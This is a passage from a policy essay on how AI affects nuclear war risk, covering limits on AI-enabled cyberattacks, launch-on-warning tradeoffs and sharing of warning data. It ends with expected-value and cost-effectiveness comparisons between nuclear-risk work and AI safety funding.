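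No such agreement is in force between the United States and China. Jiang proposes that AI should never attack nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would give only people the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on these systems. AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Sisson's rule would prevent an attack that nobody ordered but still allow a president to order one.

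A full ban would deny military planners an option that nearly all the wargame's counterforce plans included. It would also be hard to verify, because spying and preparation for sabotage look alike. In a crisis, a state that found an old intrusion might accuse its rival of breaking the agreement and conclude that an attack was close.

States can get part of the benefit on their own by separating nuclear networks from conventional ones, so that an attack on one doesn't reach the other. Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which are safeguards inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

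A state with better AI might reassure others about their second-strike forces by promising not to use it to track their submarines or mobile launchers. This would cover more than present pledges on human control, which still allow a person to order a disarming strike. For the United States, the promise would conflict with its long-standing policy of damage limitation.

A promise about software would be nearly impossible to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI systems offer no equivalent. A leading state could make such a promise more believable by limiting things a rival can see, such as the number of interceptors in orbit or the number of attack submarines it sends into the rival's home waters.

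Such limits would not prevent a software breakthrough that used existing sensors. A state that was far ahead and acting in bad faith could use its assurance to persuade a rival to leave its own forces exposed.

### When protection adds to the danger

Larger or more alert forces are harder to disarm, but they create more chances for an accident or a mistaken launch. Launch on warning makes a state safer only if it lowers the chance of a disarming strike by more than it raises the chance of launching on a false alarm, and nobody knows the size of either effect. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of a disarming strike from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent. The state is then safer if the policy adds a 0.02 per cent yearly chance of launching on a false alarm, but less safe if it adds 0.10 per cent.

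AI could raise both the benefit and the danger of firing nuclear weapons quickly. Better tracking of a state's launchers would give it more reason to fire before they are destroyed, and faster crises would raise the chance of a mistake. Making forces harder to destroy reduces the benefit of firing quickly but leaves the danger unchanged, so a state with vulnerable forces should protect them before it changes its launch posture.

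How a state protects its forces also matters. If 20 of its 100 launchers would survive an attack, it could raise that number to 40 either by building another 100 or by hiding the existing ones well enough to double their survival rate. Better hiding gives the rival no extra weapons to fear. But launchers on the road can crash, and a sudden dispersal may look like preparation for an attack. Regular peacetime dispersal would make the same movement less alarming in a crisis.

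If Russia and the United States shared warning data from their radars and satellites, either could help the other identify a false alarm. But if one side launched 20 test missiles and the other's shared reports showed only 17, the three missing launches might reveal which missile paths the other's sensors cannot cover. AI would make such gaps easier to find in years of shared data.

Delaying the warning data would make it less useful to an attacker, but it would then arrive too late to help during a live alarm. It would be safer to start by sharing data on other countries' launches, or by giving short answers to specific questions, such as whether the other side also detects a missile from a given area. Even a short answer can reveal something about a state's warning system, so states whose systems have gaps will probably share the least, although they may need the help most.

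### If AI soon makes the nuclear question moot

Work on nuclear risk keeps some expected value unless AI is certain to make it pointless. Some people think AI will soon do so by changing the world radically. A leading state might make every other arsenal useless, for example, or AI might cause a catastrophe that leaves no governments to deter. If the probability of such an outcome is q, work whose benefits would come only afterwards keeps a share 1 − q of its value, which is 70 per cent at q = 0.3 and 10 per cent at q = 0.9.

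Work that prevents a war in the years before keeps all of its value. A war in 2029 would kill just as many people whatever AI might have done in 2035. If b is the share of a measure's benefit that comes in those earlier years, the measure keeps

b + (1 − b)(1 − q)

of its value.

| When the benefit comes | Value kept at q = 0.3 | Value kept at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All afterwards, as with a submarine that enters service too late | 70% | 10% |
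| Half before and half afterwards | 85% | 55% |
| All before, as with a quick repair to a warning system | 100% | 100% |

Someone who expects AI to change everything should favour quick measures, such as launch notices and fail-safe reviews, over long-lived hardware and slow treaties. But the date of that change matters as well as its probability. If AI will make nuclear weapons irrelevant in three years and a crisis network takes two years to set up, the network can help for only one year.

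The risk in the meantime still matters. If the median expert's estimate of 5 per cent is spread evenly from 2024 to 2045, the chance of a war killing more than 10 million people is about 1.2 per cent in any five years. The superforecasters' estimate gives about 0.24 per cent. The years before a decisive AI lead could be riskier than average, because a state that expects to lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has reasons to build more weapons, put them on alert or attack the rival's AI programme.

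A nuclear crisis could also disrupt cooperation on AI. The United States and China plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes, but the same leaders would have to manage a crisis over Taiwan. In such a crisis, their armed forces might rush AI into service before it was fully tested. Disputes over Taiwan have already interrupted nuclear talks, though they did not prevent the 2024 statement on human control.

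An accident that stopped short of catastrophe might instead bring governments together, though that possibility doesn't justify risking one. About 15 per cent of the survey's participants would lower their forecast of catastrophe after an accidental nuclear explosion, and some said it could act as a wake-up call.

### The case for moving money and people elsewhere

The best argument for working on something else is that outsiders have little influence over nuclear-armed governments. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how likely each policy was to be adopted if a non-profit team received $500 million to promote it. For the crisis network, the funding raised the median expert's estimate from 15 to 25 per cent and the median superforecaster's from 10 to 18 per cent.

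Multiplying the extra chance of adoption by the cut in risk and by the risk itself gives a rough value for the grant. The experts' medians imply a reduction of 0.125 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply 0.012. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the grant costs about $40,000 per expected death prevented using the experts' medians and over $400,000 using the superforecasters'. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. A nuclear war could also kill far more than 10 million people, which would lower the network's cost per expected death prevented.

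Even so, other work would not have to achieve much to beat the smaller figure. A donor who sees a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size would only have to believe that $500 million could reduce that chance by about one part in 400. Using the experts' figures, the required reduction would be one part in 40. Someone with a high q and no special knowledge of nuclear weapons could reasonably choose AI safety on either figure.

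The argument applies less to nuclear specialists, who may have spent years learning how warning systems work or getting to know officials in rival countries. It hardly applies to governments, because a defence ministry can pay for a fail-safe review without taking money or researchers away from AI safety.

Donors who want to move only part of their money could take it first from projects that need Russia's agreement, because Russia still ties progress to US support for Ukraine. They should be slower to cut work on fail-safe reviews, which a government can begin whatever its rivals do.
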